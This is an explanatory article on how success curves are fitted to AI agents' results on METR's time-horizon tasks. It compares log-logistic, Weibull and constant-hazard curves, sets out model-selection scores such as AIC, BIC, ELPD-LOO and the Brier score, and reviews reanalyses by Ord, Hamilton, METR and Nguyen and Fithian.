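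For very short tasks, the chance of failure is approximately (t/h)^β on the log-logistic curve, ln 2·(t/h)^κ on the Weibull curve, and ln 2·(t/h) on the constant-hazard curve. Making failures ten times rarer requires tasks about ten times shorter under constant hazard, 18 times shorter under the log-logistic curve, and 54 times shorter under the Weibull curve. A low κ therefore makes an agent fail more often on very short tasks, even though it improves the agent's success rate on very long ones. Ord concludes that for a fixed 50% horizon, a lower κ isn't clearly better or worse.

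Fits to real data can disagree more than the curves in this example do. Ord cites fits by Hamilton in which the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the log-logistic curve does, and calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

The Weibull curve can also give absurd results for very short tasks. Ord puts κ for the people in METR's data at about 0.37, and their 50% horizon was about an hour and a half. With those values, their 99% horizon would be about 0.06 seconds. No real task is that short, so the curve would mean that people are never 99% reliable at anything. More likely, the fit mostly reflects how people did on tasks of minutes and hours, and is wrong for tasks of a few seconds.

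### How the middle of the curve sets its ends

Researchers can calculate an agent's 99% horizon from a two-parameter curve without observing the agent succeed 99% of the time. On the log-logistic curve, that horizon is h·99^(−1/β), and METR estimates h and β from tasks of all lengths together.

A small error in the slope then becomes a large error in the horizon at high success rates. If the 40-hour agent had β = 1 instead of 0.8, its 80% horizon would rise from 7 hours to 10, but its 99% horizon would triple, from 8 minutes to 24. This uncertainty remains even if the log-logistic formula is correct.

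Results on very short tasks also affect the middle of the curve. For each failure, METR's fitting method adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the failure's predicted probability. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 50% adds 0.69, while a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds 6.9, ten times as much. If an agent occasionally fails tasks that should be trivial, flattening the whole curve is usually the most effective way to reduce the total penalty.

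METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) demonstrates this with Claude Opus 4.6. METR changed the data so that the agent passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, and refitted the curve. The altered agent was strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was much steeper, which almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over 2 hours. The change substantially reduced the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6. METR thinks this is because that agent's horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

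A more flexible curve could let the two ends move separately. METR says it would be better to use a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, with the constraint that success never rises as tasks get longer. METR gives several reasons for keeping the simpler formula:

- The 80% horizon began as a check on the main result and was "kind of an afterthought".
- METR wanted a method that readers could easily understand.
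- The suite has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters.
- METR's analysis involves about 300,000 fits, mostly for the uncertainty intervals, and a more complicated curve would make them slower.

The shortage of tasks is the hardest of these problems to work around. Extra parameters let the data determine the ends of the curve, but this helps only if there are enough data there. Otherwise, a flexible curve mostly fits chance results on a few tasks.

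### Why METR doesn't publish 99% horizons

METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizons, though its formula could produce them. Its page of current estimates explains that an accurate 99% figure would require many more tasks, all of them very short. Such tasks are harder to design, and timing people on them reliably is harder too. The estimates would also be much more sensitive to the choice of method and to broken tasks.

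In its note on the method's limitations, METR says that its current benchmark can't support a 99% horizon at all. The benchmark would need hundreds of very different tasks at each length, because a narrow set could miss the kind of task that agents fail at in actual use. It would also need far fewer than 1% of its tasks to be faulty. If scoring errors made 2% of the tasks at every length impossible, no agent's success rate could exceed 98%, and a direct measurement would put every agent's 99% horizon at zero. A two-parameter curve fitted to the same results would still give a positive horizon, such as 8 minutes, which wouldn't reveal the faulty tasks.

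Real agents may have a limit of this kind too. In one of its alternative fits, METR multiplied the log-logistic curve by 0.995, so that an agent fails at least 0.5% of runs however easy the task is. Research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time inspired the figure, though METR says it did not choose the exact value carefully. For the 40-hour agent in the table, this change reduces the 99% horizon from 8 minutes to about 3. The agent no longer has a 99.9% horizon, because it doesn't succeed that often at any task length. The 50% horizon barely changes.

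Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve, shared by all agents, relating task length to difficulty. They found that tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. In the illustration, the log-logistic horizons for both 98% and 99% lie in this range. If success rates are nearly the same on 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, a tiny change in the measured or required success rate can move the horizon from one end of the range to the other.

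### Whether high-reliability horizons grow at the same rate

METR doesn't estimate 99% horizons, but the trends in 50% and 80% horizons are very similar, so it expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

This would hold exactly if newer agents had longer horizons but the same slope, because the 99% horizon would then grow in proportion to h on all three curves. We could know how fast it was growing without knowing which formula is right.

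The choice of formula would still affect the predicted date at which an agent reaches a given level of reliability. One illustration assumes a 40-hour horizon today, the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports, and curves that keep the shapes in the tables.

| Success rate on month-long tasks | Log-logistic | Weibull | Constant-hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 16 months | 18 months | 13 months |
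| 99% | 37 months | 46 months | 29 months |

The disagreement looks smaller when expressed in time because growth is fast. The longest and shortest 99% horizons differ 22-fold, which is about four and a half doublings, or about 16 months of growth. If growth slowed to one doubling every seven months, the same difference would equal more than two and a half years of growth.

The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same two parameters, so their matching trends are weaker evidence for METR's expectation than two independent trends would be. Even a separately measured 80% trend might not predict the trend at 99%. Agents may fall short of 80% success on long tasks mostly because of limits in ability, which better models overcome. If the failures that keep them from 99% success on short tasks come from something else, such as misread instructions or occasional careless errors, those failures could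 decline more slowly, and the 99% horizon would then grow more slowly than the published trend.

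## How do fit scores and information criteria work, and what weakens them here?

Researchers choose between success curves by scoring how well each curve predicts the passes and failures in the data. A small invented data set can show how the usual scores work.

Suppose an agent attempts 20 unrelated tasks once each. It passes eight of the ten tasks that take a person 15 minutes and two of the ten that take four hours.

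### Likelihood

The likelihood of a curve is the probability it gives to the exact outcomes that occurred. If the runs are independent, this is a product with one factor per run: S(t) for a pass and 1 − S(t) for a failure. The product is tiny, so statisticians work with its logarithm,

ln L = Σ [y·ln S(t) + (1 − y)·ln(1 − S(t))],

where y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Fitting a curve means finding the parameters that make ln L as high as possible.

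No curve can fit these data better than one that predicts exactly the observed rates, 80% and 20%. The log-logistic curve does this with a 50% horizon of one hour and β = 1, and the Weibull curve does it with a 50% horizon of 74 minutes and κ = 0.71. The constant-hazard curve has only one parameter and cannot match both rates. It fits best with a half-life of 90 minutes, which predicts 89% and 16%.

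| Curve | Parameters | ln L | AIC | BIC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-logistic | 2 | −10.01 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 0.160 |
| Weibull | 2 | −10.01 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 0.160 |
| Constant-hazard | 1 | −10.42 | 22.8 | 23.8 | 0.165 |

### AIC and BIC

A curve with more parameters can bend towards chance features of the data, so a higher likelihood alone doesn't make it better. Information criteria charge for each parameter. Liddle (2007), in *Information criteria for astrophysical model selection*, gives the two standard ones:

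AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k·ln N − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, N is the number of data points, and a lower score is better. AIC (the Akaike information criterion) estimates how much information is lost by using the curve in place of the process that produced the data. BIC (the Bayesian information criterion) approximately compares how probable the data are under each curve, averaged over the curve's possible parameter values. A small-sample version of AIC adds 2k(k + 1)/(N − k − 1).

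These penalties depend only on k and N. The log-logistic and Weibull curves both have k = 2, so their penalties are equal. Ranking the two by AIC or BIC therefore gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood, and is no more reliable for choosing between them.

The penalty helps only the constant-hazard curve. In the example, that curve has the worst fit but still gets the best score, by 1.2 points on AIC and 2.2 on BIC. The Weibull curve always fits at least as well as the constant-hazard curve, but it scores better only if its ln L is higher by more than 1 for AIC, or by more than half of ln N (1.5 here) for BIC.

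### Scores on left-out data

Cross-validation tests for overfitting directly. The researcher leaves out part of the data, fits the curve to the rest, scores its predictions for the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been left out once.

The Bayesian version that leaves out one observation at a time has the forbidding name ELPD-LOO, for expected log pointwise predictive density, leave-one-out:

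ELPD-LOO = Σ ln p(yᵢ | all the data except yᵢ).

To calculate each term in the score, researchers leave one outcome out of the fit, average the probability the curve gives it over the parameter values that are plausible given the other data, and take the log. A higher score is better. To compare two curves, they take the difference dᵢ between the curves' terms for each observation and add up the differences. The usual standard error of this total is √(n × Var(dᵢ)), where n is the number of observations.

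That standard error is often too small, partly because the terms share data: each observation helps to fit the curve that predicts every other one. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, found that the standard error is least reliable when the two models make similar predictions, when there are few observations, or when the data contain outliers that the models don't capture. METR's data seem to have all of these problems. The log-logistic and Weibull curves nearly coincide over most of the suite, there are few long tasks, and agents sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial. When the models make similar predictions, the problem can persist however much data there is.

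The choice of what to leave out also matters. Leaving out a single run hardly tests the curve on anything new if the agent has seven other runs on the same task or has attempted five near-copies of it. METR therefore leaves out a whole task family at a time, refits the agent's curve, and predicts its results on that family. Nguyen and Fithian divide TH1.1's 79 families into five groups and leave out one group at a time.

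### The Brier score and the elementary score

The Brier score is the average of (y − S(t))², the squared difference between the outcome y and the predicted probability S(t). It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Predicting 50% for every task gives a score of 0.25.

The Brier score and the log score both measure the fit of the whole curve. Nguyen and Fithian also use the elementary score, which measures the fit of a single horizon. For a success rate q, it adds a penalty of q for each failure on a task shorter than the q-horizon, and 1 − q for each pass on a task longer than it. At q = 0.8, the penalty for an unexpected failure is four times the penalty for an unexpected pass. The average penalty is lowest when the horizon is the task length at which the true success rate crosses q.

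In the invented example, the three curves have 50% horizons of 60, 74 and 90 minutes. All three horizons lie between the 15-minute and four-hour tasks, so the score penalizes each curve for the same two failures and the same two passes, and each scores 0.1 per run. Only tasks with lengths between two proposed horizons can show which horizon is better. There are usually few such tasks, which makes the score noisy, so Nguyen and Fithian average it over success rates within five percentage points of the target.

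They also plot the elementary score for every q from 0 to 1 in a Murphy diagram. The Brier score is twice the area under that plot. If one curve's score is lower at every q, that curve is better on every proper score, meaning every score that rewards honest probabilities. If the plotted lines cross, which curve is better depends on which success rates matter to the user.

### Repeated runs are not independent observations

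The likelihood formula multiplies probabilities as though every run were independent, and BIC also assumes independent data points. METR's runs are far from independent, because an agent's runs on the same task usually all succeed or all fail.

A rough calculation shows how strong the dependence is. Suppose that in some share of cases a single outcome is copied to all the runs, and that the runs are independent in the rest. To raise agreement from the 60% expected under independence to the observed 83%, that share has to be about 58%, and the correlation between two runs on the same task is then also about 0.58. For k runs on each of n tasks with correlation ρ, the formula in *Estimating Bayes factors from minimal summary statistics* (2019) gives an effective sample size of

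nk/(1 + ρ(k − 1)).

With ρ = 0.58, eight runs on one task are worth about 1.6 independent ones.

Other benchmarks show similar dependence. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. The models passed or failed all five runs on about 80% of the problems, and the median correlation was 0.74. Treating all the runs as independent made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%. The correlation varies a lot with the model and the tasks, though. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark for agents. (These two studies count all differences in difficulty between tasks.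 A success curve already explains some of those through human time, so the correlation that remains around the curve should be lower.)

To see how this affects BIC, suppose the invented agent runs each of its 20 tasks eight times and always gets the same result as before. The repeats add no information about how success depends on length, but they bring the number of runs to 160. The middle row of the table counts each task once. For the last row, suppose also that the tasks form ten families of two, and that both tasks in a family always have the same result.

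| What counts as one observation | N | Log-logistic lead in 2 ln L | BIC penalty for its extra parameter | Curve that BIC favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run | 160 | 6.6 | 5.1 | Log-logistic, by 1.6 |
| Task | 20 | 0.8 | 3.0 | Constant-hazard, by 2.2 |
| Family | 10 | 0.4 | 2.3 | Constant-hazard, by 1.9 |

Counting each run as an observation reverses which model the criterion favors. Most of the change comes from the likelihood term, which grows eightfold, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations.

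To fix this, the likelihood has to allow for the dependence, in addition to putting the number of tasks into the BIC formula. Changing the formula alone makes the problem worse, because the log-logistic curve keeps its inflated lead of 6.6 but has a penalty of only 3.0, so it comes out ahead by 3.6.

Statisticians who work with clustered data, such as repeated measurements of the same patients, have long argued about the right N. Some software packages count observations and others count patients, according to *Bayesian Information Criterion for Linear Mixed-effects Models* (2021). A simulation in *The Effective Sample Size in Bayesian Information Criterion* (2022) supports using the number of clusters for variables that differ only between clusters. Human time is such a variable, because it is the same for every run on a task. This suggests counting tasks, or task families where the tasks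 within a family behave alike.

For one agent with eight runs on every task in TH1.1, the N in BIC could be 1,824 runs, 228 tasks or 79 families, which makes the penalty for one extra parameter 7.5, 5.4 or 4.4. A large number of runs can make the curve's shape seem better known than it is. Across all agents, Zhao counts 41,629 runs in the TH1.0 data and 24,008 in TH1.1. TH1.0 has 73% more runs, but on 25% fewer tasks.

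When comparing the log-logistic and Weibull curves, the penalties cancel, so the choice of N doesn't matter, but repeated runs still inflate the likelihood. Suppose one curve leads by 1 point of BIC when each task counts once. If BIC differences are read as odds, that is about 1.6 to 1, which is very weak evidence. If each task has eight runs with the same outcome, and every run is counted, the lead becomes 8 points, or about 55 to 1. ELPD-LOO has a similar problem if it treats every run as a separate observation. The lead grows eightfold but its standard error grows only by a factor of 2.8, so a lead of one standard error looks like nearly three.

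Counting how many agents each curve fits better doesn't solve this problem either, because the agents attempted largely the same tasks. One unusual task can shift the result in the same direction for many of them.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that a false assumption of independence doesn't necessarily make the fitted success curve wrong. Repeating every run eight times in the data leaves the best-fitting parameters unchanged and only exaggerates how strongly the data support them.

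METR's own fit avoids much of the problem. It uses the agent's success rate on each task, so a task with eight runs counts no more than a task with one, and it gives less weight to tasks from large families. On TH1.1, the weights for one agent add up to at most about 134, far below 1,824. However, the weighted fit score isn't the log-probability of the observed runs, so the usual AIC and BIC penalties don't strictly apply to it.

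Another approach is to model the dependence between runs on the same task. In a beta-binomial model, the agent's chance of success on each task varies randomly around the curve's prediction, and all its runs on that task share the same chance. Repeated agreement between runs then adds little to the likelihood. METR tried this with a correlation fixed at 0.1, which is probably too low given how often the runs agree. Nguyen and Fithian estimate the correlation from the data, in a model that also allows difficulty to vary between tasks and between task families.

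### Scores average over the tasks in the suite

All these scores are sums or averages over the tasks that the suite happens to contain. Suppose one curve's log score is better than another's by 0.01 on each of the 197 TH1.1 tasks that take less than eight hours, and worse by 0.05 on each of the 31 others. Its total score is better by 0.4, even though it is worse at the lengths where people want to use it. TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so a curve's predictions beyond that length don't affect its score.

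Adding a few very long tasks may not help much. At 32 hours, the log-logistic curve from the invented example predicts a 3% success rate and the Weibull curve predicts 0.08%, which is 36 times lower. If the agent attempts five such tasks and fails them all, the Weibull curve gains only 0.15 in ln L over the log-logistic curve, because both curves predict that failure is very likely. A single pass would give the log-logistic curve a gain of 3.6, but even if that curve were exactly right, the agent would fail all five tasks 86% of the time.

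The Brier score is even less sensitive to this part of the curve. On average, a wrong prediction raises the score by the square of its error, so predicting 0.08% when the truth is 3% adds about 0.0009 per run. Predicting 55% when the truth is 50%, roughly the gap between these two curves at one hour, adds 0.0025.

Cross-validation tests whether a curve can predict success rates on a left-out family of tasks. Those tasks come from the same suite as the rest and have similar lengths, so the test also can't show whether the curve holds for tasks several times longer than any in the data.

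The scores depend somewhat on how tasks are weighted. Nguyen and Fithian report them with every task counting equally, with every family counting equally, and with METR's compromise between the two. Each weighting measures how well the curve fits a different mix of tasks. None of them gives extra weight to long tasks, and doing so would make the result depend on the few that exist.

### A few failures on trivial tasks can decide the contest

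The log score has no upper limit on the penalty for a single run. A failure that the curve gave a one-in-a-million chance adds 13.8 to the penalty. METR notes that an agent can substantially affect the likelihood by passing only 90% of a group of tasks on which the curve predicted 99.9%. If one of ten such runs fails, the curve's total penalty is 6.9, compared with 3.3 for a curve that predicted 90%.

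This matters when comparing formulas, because they differ in how quickly their predicted success rates approach 100% as tasks get shorter. For an agent with a 17-minute horizon, the matched curves from the earlier tables (β = 0.8 and κ = 0.58) predict failure on 2.4% of ten-second tasks under the log-logistic formula and 4.7% under the Weibull. If the agent attempted 66 ten-second tasks once each, matching the number of single-step tasks in TH1.1, and passed them all, the log-logistic curve would lead by 1.6 in ln L. With two failures the curves would be almost level, and with three the Weibull curve would lead.

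The effect is larger for stronger agents, since all the curves are then more confident about short tasks. If the horizon is 12 hours, one failure on a ten-second task favours the Weibull curve over the log-logistic by 1.5 in ln L, and over the constant-hazard curve by 3.5. (Refitting the curves would reduce these gaps, because each curve would bend to accommodate the failure.)

The Weibull curve could have a higher likelihood than its rival because the agent misread an instruction on a ten-second task, or because the scoring program had a bug. Neither would be evidence of whether the agent's hazard declines on tasks that take a person a week. But the same two parameters determine the curve for both short and long tasks, so a curve chosen because it fits the short tasks is also used to forecast the long ones.

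The Brier score limits the effect of any single run, because a run's squared error is at most 1. For the agent with the 12-hour horizon, the log-logistic and Weibull curves' squared errors on the failed ten-second task differ by less than 0.01. Reporting both scores, as METR does and as Nguyen and Fithian do, is therefore useful. If a curve does better on the log score but not on the Brier score, a few very surprising failures are a likely reason.

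### What a tie means

In the invented example, the log-logistic and Weibull curves tie exactly on every score in the table because any curve of this kind with two adjustable parameters can match two observed success rates. A curve that gives 80% at 15 minutes, 20% at four hours and zero from five hours onwards would also tie with them. Nothing in the data distinguishes these curves, so the tie isn't evidence that any of them is right at 32 hours.

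Real suites have many task lengths, so exact ties are unlikely, but a near-tie also gives little basis for choosing between curves. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found a near-tie in a related problem, estimating the trend in agents' ability over time. Four possible trends had almost identical Brier scores, and their ELPD-LOO scores differed by at most about 6 points. Their forecasts differed greatly, even though the trends were similar over the past.

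Two tied curves can also both be wrong. AIC and BIC only rank the candidates against each other, so they can't show whether all of them fit badly. Liddle notes that with enough data BIC will give all the weight to the best candidate even if that candidate is false. A clear win for the log-logistic curve would therefore show only that it beats the Weibull curve on the tasks tested, and a different formula could still be better than either.

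Averaging the tied curves doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the weights chosen. In the example, giving the log-logistic and Weibull curves equal weight produces a success rate of 1.6% on 32-hour tasks, almost all of it from the log-logistic curve. Giving that curve a weight of one tenth instead would lower the rate to about 0.4% and fit the 20 observed outcomes equally well.

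## What have comparisons of the fitted curves found?

### Ord's evidence for a constant hazard

Kwa and colleagues plotted the success rates of six agents against task length and fitted a log-logistic curve to each, but they didn't test that curve against any alternative. Ord drew an exponential curve on the same plots and compared the two by eye. An exponential decline also looks S-shaped when human time is on a logarithmic axis. The exponential curve fitted some agents better than the log-logistic curve and others worse, and Ord judged the two about equally good overall.

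Given equal fits, Ord preferred the exponential because it is the simplest survival curve and has one parameter instead of two. BIC gives a rough threshold for when a second parameter is justified. For one agent on TH1.1, a two-parameter curve has to raise ln L by 2.2 to 3.7 to score better than the exponential.

Ord also noted that a constant hazard would explain why the 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days respectively. This is weak evidence for a constant hazard, since the other formulas can explain the similar rates too.

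Ord called the whole analysis "merely suggestive", asked for a formal comparison of the curves, and left open whether the pattern would hold on other sets of tasks. In a footnote, Ord added that some tasks may be riskier per minute than others. Averaging over such tasks gives a curve that falls more slowly than an exponential, even if each task has a constant hazard. A poor fit would therefore be evidence against an exponential success curve, but it wouldn't rule out a constant hazard within each task.

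### Newer agents have flatter curves

Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 0.25, and Ord attributed the difference to noise. Claude Opus 4.6's ratio is much lower, at about 0.1. METR's standard fit gives it a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, whereas a constant hazard would put the 80% horizon at 3 hours 51 minutes.

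Other strong agents' ratios are also below 0.32. Zhao fitted log-logistic curves to METR's data and lists the slopes for all agents with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes. The slopes imply ratios of 0.21 to 0.29 for the five such agents in TH1.0, and 0.10 to 0.25 for the ten in TH1.1. Zhao gives no uncertainty intervals for these slopes, so any one ratio could be below 0.32 by chance, but all 15 are below it.

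Four of the agents appear in both suites.

| Agent | 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon, TH1.0 | Same ratio, TH1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Any agent with a constant hazard | 0.32 | 0.32 |

All four ratios are lower on TH1.1. The underlying models were the same, so the change must come from the tasks or from how METR ran them. The shape of an agent's success curve depends partly on the suite.

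The fitted ratios probably exaggerate the departure from a constant hazard. Occasional failures on trivial tasks and errors in the human times both flatten the whole log-logistic curve. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results to remove all failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the ratio was roughly a quarter, much closer to the constant-hazard value of 0.32 but still below it.

### A better result for constant hazard on Project Euler

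The exponential curve has done better on a set of mathematical problems. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) analysed 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematics and programming. The site records how long after a problem's publication each person submits the right answer. Holmes and Schmitt used the geometric mean of the five fastest times as the human time, since people with later times may have started later.

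Holmes and Schmitt sorted the problems by how long they take humans, divided them into six equal groups, and calculated each system's success rate in each group. If the hazard is constant, the logarithm of the success rate falls in a straight line as problem length increases, starting from 100% at zero length. Across the 22 systems with the best coverage, the median R² of such a line was 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect fit. It was 0.994 for GPT-5.4 but only 0.47 for GPT-5.1, and they have no clear explanation for the exceptions.

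Holmes and Schmitt also fitted lines that didn't have to start at 100%. If the hazard fell with task length, success would drop fastest among the shortest problems, and a straight line through the data would be below 100% at zero length. The median line was at 106% there, so these data show no sign of a falling hazard. Holmes and Schmitt caution that this result is partly automatic for the strongest systems, which solve nearly all of the shortest problems.

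This data set also includes Claude Opus 4.6. Holmes and Schmitt fitted METR's log-logistic formula to the same attempts and found a 50% horizon of 3.4 hours for Opus 4.6. Its 80% horizon was between 1 and 1.35 hours, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was between 0.30 and 0.40, compared with 0.1 on METR's suite.

One possible reason is that Project Euler problems are all similar, whereas METR's suite mixes very different kinds of task. If tasks differ less in their risk per minute, averaging over them distorts an exponential less. Holmes and Schmitt consider the good fit encouraging but not decisive evidence that fatal mistakes occur at a constant rate along a chain of reasoning. A Project Euler problem usually depends on finding one mathematical idea, and once a system has found it, little work remains that could go wrong.

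Holmes and Schmitt's test is also fairly lenient. Six averaged points can lie close to a line by chance, and with seven or eight groups the R² for GPT-5.4 fell to between 0.85 and 0.89. They dropped any group in which a system solved nothing, because zero has no logarithm, which removed some of the evidence about the longest problems. They didn't formally compare the fits of the exponential and log-logistic curves. Such a comparison would have provided little evidence about the longest problems anyway, because only three or four of the 50 problems were longer than the 50% horizons of the strongest systems.

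### Hamilton's Weibull fits

In January 2026, Hamilton used METR's public data to run the kind of formal comparison that Ord had asked for. Hamilton fitted Weibull and log-logistic curves to each agent's results and to those of the people who had attempted the tasks. As a check, Hamilton also used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates all the agents' parameters together.

The estimate of κ was below 1 for every agent. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading agents and about 0.37 for people. Larger and better models had lower hazards overall, but their κ was no lower than that of weaker models. Hamilton repeated the analysis in February with newly released METR data, which included Claude Opus 4.5, and the findings hardly changed. Hamilton warned that κ and the overall hazard are correlated and hard to estimate separately from so little data, especially for early models that failed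 almost every task.

These estimates largely repeat the evidence from the 80% horizons, because κ and METR's β both measure how steeply success falls near the 50% horizon. If the two curves have the same slope there, κ = 1 corresponds to a β of about 1.39. The ratios above come from β values of 0.61 to 1.11, which correspond to κ values of 0.44 to 0.80. Hamilton's result and the low ratios therefore describe the same pattern, in which success on METR's tasks declines more gradually than an exponential.

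In comparisons between the two-parameter curves, BIC favoured the Weibull for seven language models and the log-logistic for seven others. In the hierarchical model, BIC slightly favoured the log-logistic. The 14 language models attempted largely the same tasks, so the even split is less informative than 14 independent comparisons would be.

Hamilton found that the Weibull and log-logistic curves give nearly equal horizons for success rates between 20% and 80%, but very different ones at high reliability. Hamilton writes that the Weibull horizon is 10 times shorter than the log-logistic one, and then 100 times shorter, but gives the same success rate, 99.9%, for both figures.

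The tenfold gap between the curves is probably at a 99% success rate. If two curves have the same 50% horizon and slope, and their horizons differ tenfold at 99%, they differ about 50-fold at 99.9%. If the tenfold gap were at 99.9% instead, the gap at 99.99% would be about 26-fold, which is much further from 100-fold. Ord gives a 20-fold gap at 99% from the same analysis, which would imply about 160-fold at 99.9%. The exact ratio varies with the agent's slope, but it is on the order of ten at 99% and a hundred at 99.9%.

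### Ord's change of view

Hamilton's analysis persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard. In February 2026 Ord wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". Ord was convinced because κ was below 1 by a statistically significant margin for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, because the Weibull curve has an extra parameter.

That consistency is good evidence about METR's suite, but weaker than the number of models suggests. If a few tasks are unusually hard for their length, they flatten the curve of every agent tested on them. The Project Euler results also show that the pattern may not carry over to other kinds of task. And κ describes the success curve across tasks, so it can be below 1 even if the hazard doesn't fall during a task, as Zhao shows.

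Claude Opus 4.5 had a very long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, so Ord expected Hamilton to find that its κ was unusually low, like that of people. Hamilton instead found that its κ was similar to that of other agents, while its overall hazard was close to the human one. This puzzled Ord, who suspected that there were too few data to estimate the shape of one agent's curve.

The log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord now slightly favours the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data. Hamilton also finds the Weibull a more natural account of how agents fail. This preference depends on treating a task as something an agent survives minute by minute. Someone who treats the time a task takes humans as a measure of its difficulty, as educational testers would, could just as reasonably prefer the log-logistic. Ord also relied on plausibility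 when he chose the exponential curve in 2025, and the data went against that choice within a year.

### METR's contest between twelve fits

In March 2026, METR compared its standard curve with eleven alternatives on TH1.1. Most were ways to stop a few failures on very easy tasks from distorting the rest of the curve.

| Alternative | What it changes |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed-slope logistic | All agents share one value of β |
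| Logistic with a reliability ceiling | Success can never exceed 99.5% |
| Beta-binomial logistic | Adds a ceiling, and allows runs on the same task to be correlated |
| Cauchy | Replaces the logistic curve with one that approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly |
| Weibull | Uses the same survival curve as Hamilton |
| Least-squares logistic | Minimises squared errors instead of maximising the likelihood |
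| Least-squares Cauchy | Does the same with the Cauchy curve |
| LOESS | Fits a separate straight line around each task length, giving nearby tasks more weight |
| Monotone spline | Joins smooth pieces into a curve that never rises |
| Isotonic regression | Finds the best-fitting curve that never rises, with no formula for its shape |
| Rolling average | Averages success on all tasks within a factor of two in length |

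The Cauchy curve is the most extreme of the formulas. If it has the same slope at the horizon as a log-logistic curve with β = 0.8, it gives an 11% chance of failure on tasks a hundred times shorter than the horizon, compared with 2.5% for the log-logistic.

METR scored each method on its predictions for task families left out of the fit. The fixed-slope logistic did best on both log score and squared error. LOESS, the Weibull curve, the standard logistic and the logistic with a ceiling did slightly worse, with scores similar to one another.

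METR settled on the fixed slope after first pulling each agent's slope towards the average of all agents. Predictions improved the more it did this, so it gave every agent the same slope. For twenty agents, this reduces the number of parameters from 40 to 21. The agents' true slopes may still differ, but METR's data are too noisy to estimate the differences well enough to improve predictions. This result agrees with Hamilton's finding that κ doesn't change systematically as models improve, and it may explain Ord's puzzle about Opus 4.5.

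The shared slope puts every agent's 80% horizon, including Opus 4.6's, at about a fifth of its 50% horizon. That ratio corresponds to a β of about 0.84, or a κ of about 0.6. The fit that predicts best therefore also gives a ratio well below the constant-hazard value of 0.32, and this result doesn't depend on an unusual slope for any one agent.

The near-tie among the other methods offers only limited reassurance. METR included an older version of its own fit, which contained a mistake that made the curves too shallow. Correcting the mistake had reduced the 50% horizons of recent agents by up to 20%, yet the old and new versions predicted the left-out families about equally well. If cross-validation can't detect an error that large at the 50% horizon, it is unlikely to distinguish curves that differ mainly at 99% or on month-long tasks.

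### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian found a curve that predicts better than any version of the log-logistic they tried. In October 2026 they reanalysed the results of 26 agents on TH1.1's 228 tasks. They first confirmed METR's finding about the shared slope, which did better than separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures, and then used the shared-slope logistic as their baseline.

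That curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian's Model 1 drops this assumption. It sets the log-odds that agent j completes a task of length t to

αⱼ − β·f(log₂ t),

where αⱼ is the agent's ability and f is a spline that converts human time into difficulty. The spline can bend anywhere but can't fall, and it is the same for all agents. If f were a straight line, Model 1 would reduce to the shared-slope logistic.

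Model 2 also gives each task its own difficulty. The spline sets the typical difficulty for a given human time, and each task family and each task can be harder or easier than typical. If most agents fail a certain ten-minute task, for example, the model assigns it a higher difficulty than is typical for its length. The success curve is an average over the difficulties that a task of length t might have. Model 2 also allows an agent's repeated runs on the same task to be correlated.

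On data left out of the fit, both models did better than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 measures. The measures were four scores (the log score, the Brier score, and the elementary scores for the 50% and 80% horizons), each calculated with three ways of weighting the tasks.

METR's splines had not outperformed the logistic curve, probably because METR fitted a separate spline to each agent. One agent's results on 228 tasks aren't enough to determine a flexible curve. Nguyen and Fithian's spline uses the results of all 26 agents at once and has fewer places where it can bend.

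Most of the improvement comes from the part of the curve between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, where tasks hardly get harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time. A horizon that grows from 3 minutes to 30 therefore reflects a much smaller gain in ability than one that grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

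None of the three formulas can reproduce this flat stretch. For an agent with a ten-minute horizon, a log-logistic curve with β = 0.8 falls from 78% at 2 minutes to 29% at 30 minutes. The matching Weibull curve falls from 76% to 27%, and the constant-hazard curve from 87% to 13%. Nguyen and Fithian's curves stay nearly level over the same range.

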